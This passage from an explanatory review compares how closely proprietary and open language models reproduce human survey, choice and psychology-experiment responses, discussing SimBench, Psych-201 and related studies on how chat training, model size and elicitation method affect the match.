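Of the five language models, only Minerva-7B beat chance in the first experiment (p = 0.018). It is small, but its makers trained it from scratch with Italian as a primary language, while the other four were trained mostly on English. The result would fit the idea that learning a language's spelling patterns matters more than model size on this task.

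The evidence for that idea is weak. Minerva gave no valid answer to some items, and on the 35 items that every model answered, its agreement falls to 57.2%, just short of significance (p = 0.052). Chen and colleagues also tried a second prompt, which told the model to answer as a native Italian speaker, so there were ten tests in all. If every model were guessing and the tests were independent, there would be about a one-in-six chance of at least one result as strong as Minerva's.

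Neither experiment separates proprietary from open models. In the second, Minerva was at or below chance, while all four larger models beat chance under at least one prompt. The best scores were 59.7% for the proprietary GPT-4o and 58.9% for the open DeepSeek-V3.

### When the more accurate models are less like people

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared 46 models with 142 people on 433 short puzzles about everyday events. In one, soup is on the table and somebody turns on the stove. People tend to say the soup gets warmer, even though it isn't on the stove.

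People answered 71% of the puzzles correctly. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, matched them most closely, although it got only 61% right. Its average confidence in the right answer for each kind of puzzle correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy. GPT-5.2 got 87% right and DeepSeek-R1 90%, but they matched people less closely because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

CogGym shows the opposite tendency. Across the 11 experiments with published accuracy figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people's responses more closely where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs (r = 0.72). People averaged 79% correct in those experiments. A stronger model probably matches people better when they are mostly right and worse when they share a systematic mistake, so a benchmark's mix of tasks can favour either proprietary or open models.

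Earlier comparisons also disagree. *HLB* (Duan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) found the open Llama models more human-like than OpenAI's models across ten language experiments. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) found that open models took fewer risks than proprietary ones after adjusting for other features, but warned that missing information about proprietary models could make such estimates less precise.

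### What else differs between the groups

If proprietary models score higher, the cause must be among the several things that tend to go with private weights, because keeping the weights private doesn't itself make a model's answers more or less human.

Larger open models in CogGym tend to score higher, with a correlation of 0.81 between size and text R². The four Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters (weights) score 0.12, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.49. Comparing all proprietary models with all open ones would therefore partly compare large models with small ones, since only open models in the benchmark are known to be that small. The trend is hard to see above about 30 billion parameters. DeepSeek V3.2 has 671 billion and Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion, but both score 0.40, less than the much smaller Qwen3.5 Flash.

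The two groups also differ in post-training. Proprietary models are available only as finished assistants, sometimes with hidden instructions from the company, while the 42 open models that Studdiford and Lupyan tested include base models. CogGym reduces this difference by using chat models almost throughout, but it turns on step-by-step reasoning wherever a model offers it, so only some of the models reason before answering.

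Access to probabilities affects what researchers can measure. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) covers only open models because its method needs the probability of each complete answer, which proprietary services don't provide. Some services do reveal the probabilities of single tokens, and using them can change a score. In an example from Conde and colleagues, a model rates the familiarity of "zucchini" on a five-point scale, with a probability of 10% for 3, 50% for 4 and 40% for 5. Its most likely answer is 4, but the probability-weighted average is 4.3, which allows finer distinctions between words.

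Studdiford and Lupyan could measure how strongly open models preferred the right answer to the wrong one, but for models they reached through a service, they recorded only whether the answer was right. They also calculated right-or-wrong scores for the open models, which allows a fairer comparison, but their detailed results use the finer measure. They grouped DeepSeek-R1 with the closed models because they reached it through a service, although anyone can download its weights. A study's "proprietary" group may therefore depend on how the researchers ran the models.

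Memory of published studies could also favour one group of models. Wu and colleagues showed models the materials of 175 experiments, without the authors' names or the results, and asked which paper each came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of them. On average, proprietary models named 3.26% of the titles and open models 0.11%. In the three models they checked, better recall of titles was not significantly associated with a closer match to human responses. Memorised results therefore probably don't explain Gemini's lead, though a model could remember a finding without remembering the paper's title.

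### Matching models by date and size

Companies don't publish the sizes of most proprietary models, so outsiders can't properly match them with open models by size. Release dates are public, so the table pairs some CogGym models that came out at about the same time and gives their R² on text.

| Released | Proprietary | Open | Proprietary lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2024 | GPT-4o, 0.52 | Llama 3.1 70B, 0.48 | 0.04 |
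| July 2024 | GPT-4o mini, 0.43 | Llama 3.1 8B, 0.35 | 0.08 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 mini, 0.47 | GPT-OSS 120B, 0.49 | −0.02 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.59 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.50 | 0.09 |

All eight scores have a standard error of 0.03, so each gap has an error of about 0.04. The two largest gaps are about twice that error, and the other two are no larger than it. The August 2025 pair is the most informative because OpenAI made both models and released them within days of each other. In that pair, the proprietary model, GPT-5 mini, has no lead. This is only one pair, though, and GPT-5 mini was not OpenAI's strongest model at the time.

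Proprietary models still lead on images when compared with open models released around the same time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.58 and Qwen3.5 Flash scores 0.39, though both came out in early 2026. Gemini is probably much larger, so size could account for some of that gap.

Wu and colleagues separated the effects of size and release date with a regression on the open models, whose sizes are known. Larger models fitted people better on text, images and video. Among models of the same size, a release one year later was associated with a text R² only 0.01 higher, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for images was also not significant, and video showed a small improvement of 0.026 a year. For example, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B are nearly the same size and came out more than a year apart, but both score 0.35 on text.

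A newer release of an open model can match human responses less closely than an older one. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tests whether models reproduce how people's answers to one questionnaire relate to their answers to another. The newest of three Llama releases did worst on two of the three measures. Judging by GPT-4.5's word ratings, proprietary models may not always score higher with a new version either.

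### Newer models

CogGym's models date from April 2024 to April 2026, so its results cover Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, but not the newer Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The pseudoword results are for even older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

*Kolab* (2026), a benchmark of people working with AI agents on long tasks, includes the more recent GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses. On 279 cases from 32 participants, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.713, an unspecified Claude model 0.699 and the better of two open Qwen models 0.560. In a related experiment with 349 cases from 37 participants, Claude came first with 0.533, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 0.511 and the same Qwen model with 0.375. Both Qwen models have only about 30 billion parameters and belong to an older generation, so a larger,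 newer open model might have come closer.

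## Why does the kind of question change which model looks most human?

Some questions get nearly the same answer from everyone, while others divide people evenly. A model can match people closely on one kind and badly on the other, so the mix of questions in a benchmark helps decide which model ranks first. Much of the evidence comes from SimBench, the benchmark that contains the household-finances question. Hu and colleagues released it in October 2025 and later revised it. Its 20 datasets include opinion surveys from several continents, personality tests, gambles, moral dilemmas and ratings of jokes. Every question is multiple choice, and every score measures how closely a model matches a group of people.

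### Scores relative to a uniform guess

SimBench compares each model with a guess that gives every option the same share. With P for people's distribution of answers, Q for the model's and U for the uniform guess, the score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than the uniform guess. In the household example, the model's total variation distance from people was 0.11. The uniform guess, which gives 20% to each of the five answers, would have been 0.27 away, so the model would score 100 × (1 − 0.11/0.27), or 59.

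This formula fails when people split evenly, because the uniform guess is then exactly right and the denominator is zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the uniform guess's average distance over the whole dataset.

The researchers tested 45 models on two sets of questions. The first has 7,167 questions about a dataset's whole population, such as US workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. The second has 6,343 questions, all from five large surveys, about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49. The table gives some of the models' overall scores and the average distance between their answers and people's answers on each set.

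| Model | Type | Overall score | Distance, whole populations | Distance, narrower groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chat, proprietary | 40.80 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| GPT-4.1 | Chat, proprietary | 34.55 | 0.212 | 0.206 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chat, open | 34.52 | 0.211 | 0.212 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | Chat, proprietary | 28.99 | 0.235 | 0.214 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Chat, open | 27.61 | 0.229 | 0.246 |
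| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat, open | 16.56 | 0.277 | 0.247 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Base, open | 15.90 | 0.271 | 0.297 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Base, open | 13.34 | 0.268 | 0.300 |
| Uniform guess | – | 0 | 0.335 | 0.362 |

Ten of the 45 models scored below zero. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so the scores describe models from that period. The reasons scores differ between questions are likely to stay relevant for longer.

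The models' ranking changes between the two sets. The Qwen chat model is closer to people than o4-mini on the first set, which covers whole populations, but further away on the second, which covers narrower groups. The two base models match people better than the Llama chat model does on the first set and clearly worse on the second. Part of the reason may be that people agree more in the second set, where the uniform guess is further from their answers.

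### Where people agree and where they divide

Hu and colleagues measure disagreement with normalized entropy. If pₖ is the share of people who choose option k out of K options, then

H = −(Σ pₖ log pₖ) / log K

The value is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people spread evenly over the options. On a yes-or-no question, a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47 and a 55/45 split has 0.99.

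Hu and colleagues calculated how much chat training changed the score for 13 pairs of a base model and its chat version, then averaged the changes over questions with similar entropy. Where people largely agreed, chat training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as disagreement grew and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, which is roughly a 76/24 split on a yes-or-no question. Above that, chat training lowered the score. The correlation between entropy and gain was −0.942.

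The correlation is that strong partly because averaging removes the variation between individual questions. Hu and colleagues' regression on individual questions explained only 17% of the variation in distance, even with the dataset and the model included. The direction was still the same. As entropy went from 0 to 1, the distance fell by about 0.25 for base models and rose by about 0.10 for chat models.

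This can change which model looks most human. In an invented example, people split 90/10 on question 1 and 55/45 on question 2. A uniform 50/50 guess is 0.40 away from the human split on question 1 and 0.05 away on question 2, so the scores use the average of these distances, 0.225, as the denominator.

| | Question 1 (people: 90/10) | Distance | Score | Question 2 (people: 55/45) | Distance | Score |
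|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 95/5 | 0.05 | 78 | 85/15 | 0.30 | −33 |
| Base model | 70/30 | 0.20 | 11 | 60/40 | 0.05 | 78 |
| Uniform guess | 50/50 | 0.40 | −78 | 50/50 | 0.05 | 78 |

The base model wins on average, 44 to 22. But the same two models would tie on a benchmark with five questions like the first for every three like the second, and the chat model would win if the share of agreement questions were any larger.

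The uniform guess in the last row of the table does as well as the base model on question 2, so a model can score well on divided questions without any information about people. Hu and colleagues interpret the base models' success as evidence that these models preserve the diversity of human opinion. Some of it may be vagueness, since the best base model scored only 15.90 overall and several were close to zero. A better test would be whether base models can predict which way people lean when the split is 60/40.

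### Two opposite effects of chat training

The best models in SimBench are all chat models, even though chat training hurts performance on questions that divide people. Hu and colleagues try to explain this with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that works through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Here the intermediate variable is the entropy of the model's predictions.

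The analysis uses two regressions, both adjusted for the dataset, the model family and how divided people were. In the first, chat training lowered the entropy of the predictions by 0.11. In the second, each extra unit of entropy was associated with 15.60 more points. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, a loss of 1.74 points from narrower predictions (the figures above are rounded). The direct effect was a gain of 6.46 points, which leaves a net gain of 4.72.

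Hu and colleagues attribute the direct effect to chat models being better at following instructions and taking on a described identity. That is plausible, but the 6.46 points are everything that remains after accounting for entropy, including any effect of obtaining the answers differently. Base models' answers were read from token probabilities, while chat models stated percentages. The loss of 1.74 points is an average over SimBench's particular questions. Narrower predictions help where people agree, so a benchmark with more agreement could show no loss.

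Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found a similar pattern with newer models and a different method. They collected 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and asked ten people which action was better. Each of 25 models then gave free-form advice on every dilemma 20 times. When the ten people were evenly split, the models still gave the same advice more than 91% of the time on average. Even ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time.

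The prompt required the models to commit to one action but didn't specify which, so it can't fully explain why they kept choosing the same one. It also didn't ask them to imitate the public, and a good adviser may well give everyone the same advice. The result therefore shows how narrow the models' own answers are, but it is weaker evidence of how well they could describe a divided public.

Models can also fail to match people on questions where people agree. In one dilemma, a user had five minutes left to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people advised waiting, but Grok 4 advised booking. When 80% to just under 90% of people agreed, the strongest models sided with the majority a little over 80% of the time, while the smaller ones did barely better than chance. Questions with a clear majority can therefore separate strong models from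 weak ones, but on evenly divided questions nearly all the models gave answers that were too uniform.

### Why training might narrow the answers

Hu and colleagues explain the narrowing with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

KL(P‖Q) generally differs from KL(Q‖P), so the order of P and Q matters. Training a base model minimizes KL(text‖model), a sum weighted by how often each answer appears in the text. If an answer is common in the text and the model gives it almost no probability, the penalty is very large, so the model has to leave some probability on every answer that people write.

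Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people rate highly, and usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. Together, these amount to minimizing KL(model‖target), a sum weighted by the model's own probabilities. An answer that the model never gives adds nothing to the sum, so the model can concentrate on one popular answer and leave out the rest. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this "mode seeking", as opposed to "mode covering", where a mode is a peak in the distribution.

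This can't be the whole explanation. On a question with two options, a model could match any target exactly, and both divergences would then be zero. The target itself must have become narrower. For this kind of training, it is

target(x) ∝ base(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

where r(x) is the reward for answer x and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model splits 55/45, the more popular answer earns 1 more unit of reward, and β is 0.5. The popular answer's weight is multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and the split becomes 90/10. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the collapse onto one answer to the goal of maximizing average reward, with the penalty merely holding it back.

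Either way, the theory concerns a model's own answers. It fits the repeated advice in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study better than it fits SimBench, where chat models estimate what percentage of other people would choose each option. A model could always give the same answer and still correctly estimate that half the public disagrees.

SimBench's results for the OLMo 2 models, whose makers released versions from several stages of training, also complicate the theory. The first stage after the base model teaches it to imitate example conversations, which is mode-covering training. Yet scores fell at this stage for all three sizes, from 15.90 to 11.28 for the largest. The next stage, which trains on preferences between answers, raised the scores of the two larger models and lowered the smallest model's score. These overall scores don't isolate the divided questions, and the initial fall may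 also come from the switch to stated percentages, which happens at the same point.

### Stating an opinion and making a choice

The five best models in SimBench did better on opinion surveys than on tasks where people choose an action. The best score on OpinionQA, the US survey data that includes the household question, was about 60. Scores were lower for choices between gambles and for the Moral Machine, where people decide whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail.

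One of the gambles is a choice between two options. The first offers a 95% chance of winning $26 and a 5% chance of losing $1, and the second offers a 95% chance of winning $21 and a 5% chance of winning $23. The first is worth $24.65 on average and the second $21.10, but the second can't lose money. To predict how people will split between them, a model has to estimate how many will accept a lower average payoff to avoid a possible loss. People have written a great deal about their political opinions, and probably much less about choices like this one.

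Noise in the human data makes the gambles look harder than they are, because each gamble has only 17 responses on average. If people were evenly divided, a sample of 17 would typically miss the true share by about 0.10, so even a perfect model would appear to be that far from people. But noise can't explain the poor scores on the Moral Machine, where each question has 4,601 responses on average.

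The gap between opinions and choices also depends on the measure. Hu and colleagues' regression on individual questions uses raw distances instead of scores. After adjusting for how divided people were, it puts models about 0.10 closer to people on the gambles than on Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries. Adjusted distances are also smaller for the gambles than for every other opinion survey except OpinionQA. The discrepancy probably comes from the score's denominator. If people's choices between gambles are often nearly even, a uniform guess is hard to beat and small errors lower the score a lot. The low scores therefore mean that models improve little on a uniform guess for gambles, not that their predictions are further off.

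Hu and colleagues see this as a "value-action gap", a mismatch between the values a model states and the actions it chooses. Comparing unrelated surveys and gambles can't establish such a gap, but Taubenfeld and colleagues tested for one directly. They turned items from personality questionnaires into statements about giving advice, asked models how far they agreed, and compared the replies with the models' advice on dilemmas based on the same statements. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The questionnaire replies often didn't help predict which models would give the most impulsive advice. A ranking based on personality questionnaires may therefore not carry over to tasks where models give advice.

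### Traits that people disapprove of

Even the best models did very badly on some personality and belief questions, often worse than a uniform guess. One of these datasets measures Machiavellianism, the view that results and manipulation matter more than morality. A typical item is the advice to keep your true motives to yourself unless you can gain something by revealing them. Another dataset measures belief in conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the US government knowingly assisted the 11 September 2001 attacks.

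Chat training discourages models from endorsing such statements, and Hu and colleagues suggest that it also makes them worse at simulating people who do. Their results by dataset can't confirm this, because they cover only the top five models, all chat models. The suggestion would have stronger support if the base versions of open models did much better on these questions than the chat versions.

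There are other possible explanations. Models did just as badly at predicting how funny people find jokes, which has less to do with disapproval. The people who took the Machiavellianism test were volunteers on a personality-test website, and may be unusual in ways the prompt doesn't describe.

The difficulty varies by model. GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a questionnaire on right-wing authoritarianism, which includes submission to authority and hostility to outsiders. That was exceptionally high, although it was only the third-best entry overall. The questionnaire has 22 items, so the score may be weak evidence of how GPT-4.1 handles other unpopular views.

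A milder version of the same problem appears in Taubenfeld and colleagues' dilemmas. In one, a manager who is as afraid of layoffs as their team asks whether to admit it. Nine in ten people advised hiding the fear, while Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it on the grounds that vulnerability builds trust. Overall, the models tended to encourage emotional expression where people preferred composure.

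### Religious and political groups

The match also depends on whose answers the model has to reproduce. Using the same survey questions, Hu and colleagues compared each model's score for the whole population with its score for a specific group. The table gives the average change for the top five entries, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning turned on.

| Characteristic that defines the group | Change in score | Model | Change in score |
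|---|---|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.91 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | −4.61 |
| Political party or ideology | −4.97 | GPT-4.1 | −3.94 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.83 | DeepSeek-R1 | −3.79 |
| Age | −1.50 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −3.13 |
| Gender | −1.24 | DeepSeek-V3 | −1.27 |

A model that ignored the description of the group would still match religious people less closely than women or the young if religion affected the answers more than sex or age did. Suppose 80% of regular worshippers and 20% of other people agree with a statement, while 52% of men and 48% of women do. A model that answers 50% for everyone is wrong by 30 points for both worshippers and others, but by only two points for men and women. The losses may therefore reflect how much religion matters to the answers, rather than how well models understand religious people.

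Hu and colleagues also chose questions on which groups differed strongly, so losses on ordinary survey questions would probably be smaller. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026) describes a related failure in which models given few details about people tend to reduce real variety to simplified types.

A small loss doesn't make a model the best choice for simulating groups. DeepSeek-V3 lost the least of the five, yet its average distance on the narrower groups was 0.218, higher than GPT-4.1's 0.206 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.183. Hu and colleagues don't break the losses down by model and group together, so it's unknown whether one model is better at simulating religious people and another at simulating political groups.

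### Preferences and beliefs

More capable models can become more human-like on one kind of question and less so on another. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested this on 12 models from 2022 to 2024. They collected 100 answers from each model to each of 16 classic questions on which people tend to depart from economists' standards of rationality.

Six of the questions concern preferences. In one, people receive $1,000 and can then take either another $500 for certain or an even chance of another $1,000. Most take the $500. In a second scenario, they receive $2,000 and must either lose $500 for certain or take an even chance of losing $1,000. Most gamble. Yet in both scenarios the choice is between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of rational choice, the change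 of wording shouldn't matter.

The other ten questions are about beliefs, and most involve judging probabilities or evidence. One tests for the gambler's fallacy, which is expecting tails after a run of heads.

Bini and colleagues call an answer human-like if it repeats the most common human departure from rationality. A model that makes that departure every time would count as perfectly human-like, even if its answers don't match the distribution of human answers. The table averages their results for the four large, newer models over each set of questions.

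| Model | Human-like answers, preferences | Human-like answers, beliefs | Rational answers, beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 7% | 84% |
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 48% | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 47% | 15% | 85% |

Of the four models, Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most human-like on preferences and the least human-like on beliefs. The rank correlation between the two orderings is −0.8, though four models are too few for this to be more than an illustration.

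Whether these models look more human than their predecessors also depends on the kind of question. In the January 2026 draft, the newer models were 27 percentage points more likely to give human-like answers about preferences. On beliefs, they were 33 points less likely to give human-like answers and 41 points more likely to give rational ones.

The evidence on model size is weaker. Larger models were 24 points more likely than smaller ones to be rational about beliefs. On preferences they were 33 points less likely to be rational, but the 22-point rise in human-like answers wasn't statistically significant. So the summary that larger models become more human-like on preferences overstates the result. The model sizes are also uncertain, because most are unofficial estimates, and the study treats GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4 although neither has a published size. There were also only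 six preference questions, which is very few even if each model answers them many times.

Two more experiments only partly support the pattern. In the first, models saw a chart of 40 past values of a random process and predicted the next ones. People usually expect such a process to stay near its latest value for longer than it does. The smaller models made the same mistake. The larger models mostly avoided it when predicting one step ahead but made it when predicting five steps ahead.

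In the second, models saw a stock's price chart and decided how much to invest. People invest more when visually striking parts of the chart show good returns. Larger models were closer to this behaviour than smaller ones, but mainly because the smaller models tended to do the opposite. Adding up each larger model's estimates gives a positive effect for Claude 3 Opus and slightly negative effects for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

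Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power help models answer belief questions correctly. A simpler possibility is that the models' training data included discussions of these famous problems. Discussions of the gambler's fallacy explain the right answer, while discussions of risky choices often focus on what people typically choose. Testing models on new questions with the same structure would help separate these explanations.

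### Does general knowledge explain the scores?

Hu and colleagues also examined how SimBench scores correlate with scores on other tests. The strongest correlation, 0.94, was with MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning across many academic subjects. The correlation with a test of advanced mathematics was only 0.48. They conclude that simulating people depends on broad, knowledge-intensive reasoning.

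These correlations are based on eight models. A rough 95% interval for the knowledge test runs from 0.69 to 0.99, so a strong relationship is likely. For the mathematics test, the interval runs from −0.34 to 0.89. The two intervals overlap substantially, so the data don't firmly establish that knowledge matters more than mathematical skill.

They also don't show that knowledge is the cause. Larger models tend to do better at most things, including SimBench. The chat versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored −0.15, 16.56 and 28.40, although going from 12 to 27 billion parameters made no significant difference among the Gemma 3 chat models. If size improves both a model's knowledge and how well it simulates people, the two will correlate even if neither affects the other.

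Extra reasoning didn't help much either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it reasoned before answering, and GPT-4.1's fell from 34.55 to 33.11. More reasoning effort raised o4-mini's score from 27.77 to 28.99. These results suggest that a lack of reasoning ability wasn't what limited the models' scores, though knowledge could still matter.

A fairer test would compare models of similar size and training that differ in what they know, and would report separate correlations for different kinds of question. An overall correlation could easily hide the fact that the relationship reverses for some kinds. On Bini and colleagues' belief questions, the more capable models gave fewer human-like answers, so on a benchmark of such questions, human-likeness could correlate negatively with general knowledge.

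## Does chat training make models less like people?

Chat training makes models worse at reproducing the variety in individual people's answers, but in larger models it tends to improve estimates of how a whole group will answer. SimBench scores those group estimates, and chat models hold all its top places. Psych-201, which Binz and colleagues released in May 2026, tests how well models match individuals, and base models do better on it.

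### One participant at a time

Psych-201 holds transcripts of whole sessions from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments, with 25,906,599 responses in all. In one experiment, people see strings of letters and press E for a real English word or R for anything else. The participant in the paper's example correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk" but also pressed it for "seaplane". To predict this person's responses well, a model has to assign some probability to the mistake.

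Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with versions trained to follow instructions, reason or process images. For each experiment, they calculated an effect size called Cohen's d, the difference between the two versions' negative log-likelihoods divided by the standard deviation. On average, the trained versions matched human responses less closely than their base models, by 0.11 for the instruction-trained models, 0.14 for the reasoning models and 0.07 for the vision models.

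Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, so these differences are slight, but the base model won almost every comparison. The best model overall was Qwen2.5-72B, with a score of 1.557, which is equivalent to giving each human response a probability of about 21% (e^−1.557).

The scoring method takes a model's probabilities directly from the transcript, so the reasoning models could not reason first. The transcripts also lacked the markers that normally separate a user's messages from a chat model's replies. Adding the markers made the chat models' scores worse.

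The gap averaged 0.18 in psycholinguistics, 0.12 in reasoning tasks and 0.06 in economic games, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they model human language, and that reasoning training replaces human shortcuts with correct answers.

The gap has also grown with each Qwen generation. For instruction-trained models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so newer chat models aren't necessarily less human-like than older ones. They may have improved more slowly than the base models.

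Adding personal details barely helped. Binz and colleagues put an interview before the transcript, covering details such as the participant's age, nationality and education. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, and was just as small in experiments on how behaviour changes with age, possibly because a person's earlier responses already reveal most of what the details could add.

### More than narrower answers

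A simple explanation for the gap would be that chat models favour the same options as base models but assign them too much probability. Suppose people split 60/40 between two options and a base model predicts exactly that, for a negative log-likelihood of 0.67. If training sharpens the prediction to 95/5, the score worsens to 1.23, but the model's top choice is the same and still matches 60% of people.

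Binz and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy, using experiments with a fixed set of options. The post-trained models were less accurate too, so training must have changed which answers they gave the highest probability. Excess certainty could still account for much of the gap. To find out how much, researchers could flatten each chat model's probabilities by the best-fitting amount and recalculate the scores.

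### Where the two benchmarks disagree

SimBench includes 13 pairs of a base model and its chat version. The chat version scores higher in seven pairs, all of them models with at least 12 billion parameters. The base version scores higher in the other six, all of them models with at most 13 billion. The table shows some of the pairs.

| Pair | Base score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.84 | −12.04 |
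| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.12 | −0.15 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.83 | 9.59 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.92 | 20.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.21 | 16.56 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.34 | 27.61 |

SimBench's results therefore differ from Psych-201's mainly for larger models. The difference is clearest for Qwen2.5-72B, whose base version is the best model in Psych-201 but scores less than half as high as its chat version in SimBench.

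The benchmarks differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Psych-201 | SimBench |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | One person's response | A group's percentages |
| What it reads | The session so far | A single question |
| Base model's answer | Token probabilities | Token probabilities |
| Chat model's answer | Token probabilities | Stated percentages |
| Measure | Negative log-likelihood | Total variation distance, rescaled |

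The change from individuals to groups probably matters least. If a prompt contains nothing that distinguishes one person from another, the average negative log-likelihood is

−Σ pₖ log qₖ = −Σ pₖ log pₖ + KL(P‖Q)

where pₖ is the share of people who choose option k and qₖ is the model's probability for it. The first term on the right is the same for every model, and the second is zero only when the model's distribution matches the group's. The best predictor of individuals is then also the model with the right group percentages. The two measures can still rank imperfect models differently, because negative log-likelihood penalizes near-zero probabilities much more heavily.

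### Ways to obtain a distribution

Researchers have more evidence about how the model gives its answer. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares three methods. SimBench uses two of them, token probabilities and stated percentages. In the third, the model writes 30 letters in a row, as if 30 people had answered, and the researchers count how often each letter appears.

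The researchers first told models the bias of a coin and asked for a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated bias, but both other methods reproduced it quite well. They then used opinion surveys and ratings of how likely people were to read certain books. The table gives the average total variation distance from people's responses for the three models tested with every method.

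| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.244 | 0.291 |
| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.328 | 0.318 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.455 |

Of the three models, GPT-4 is the best at stating percentages and the worst on token probabilities, while GPT-3.5 is the worst at stating percentages and the best on token probabilities. The 95% intervals extend only about 0.01 either side, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences. With token probabilities, all three models do worse than a uniform guess, which scores 0.363. The sequence method is also limited by sampling error, since even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average.

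Rescaling GPT-4's token probabilities to make them less extreme cut its distance from 0.550 to 0.273, so about half of its error came from excess certainty. The same kind of correction only reduced Llama's distance to 0.469. The correction may have been poorly chosen, since making all the probabilities equal would have reduced the distance to 0.363.

*Speak vs. Know* (2026) also found that stated percentages were the best single method. Hu and colleagues ran a similar check before choosing SimBench's design. Every chat model they tested scored much higher with stated percentages than with token probabilities, and many scored far below zero with token probabilities. The token-probability prompt may partly explain the low scores, because it tells the model that it is a group of people and asks for one option. A chat model could reasonably pick the group's most popular answer.

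Hu and colleagues therefore used the method that suited each kind of model. That is sensible for finding the best simulator, but it makes SimBench's comparison of base and chat models a comparison of methods too. If SimBench had used token probabilities for both, the chat models would probably have lost many of the comparisons they won.

### The same questions, both ways

Grief-Albert and colleagues tested this most directly. They gave three pairs of models 59 survey questions about the economy. In one condition, each model answered many times in its own words, each time as a single respondent, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's options. In the other, each model stated percentages for the options. The table shows the average total variation distance between the models' answers and people's, for the whole population and six groups.

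| Pair | Individual replies, base | Individual replies, chat | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

When both versions give individual replies, the base model always matches human responses more closely, as in Psych-201. A SimBench-style test would compare the base model's replies with the chat model's stated percentages. The two larger chat models then match human responses better than their base models do, and the smallest does worse, as in SimBench.

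The difference in method alone accounts for slightly more than half of the larger chat models' advantage in that mixed comparison. For Olmo 3 32B, having the base model state percentages lowers its distance by 0.051, and chat training lowers it by another 0.038. By Wasserstein distance, however, the two larger base models do slightly worse when they state percentages, so the whole advantage comes from chat training. The evidence is also limited, covering only three model pairs and one survey topic.

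When base models played different groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, the gaps between groups in their individual replies were about 70% as large as the real ones. The chat models' gaps were about twice as large as the real ones, so they tended to caricature the groups.

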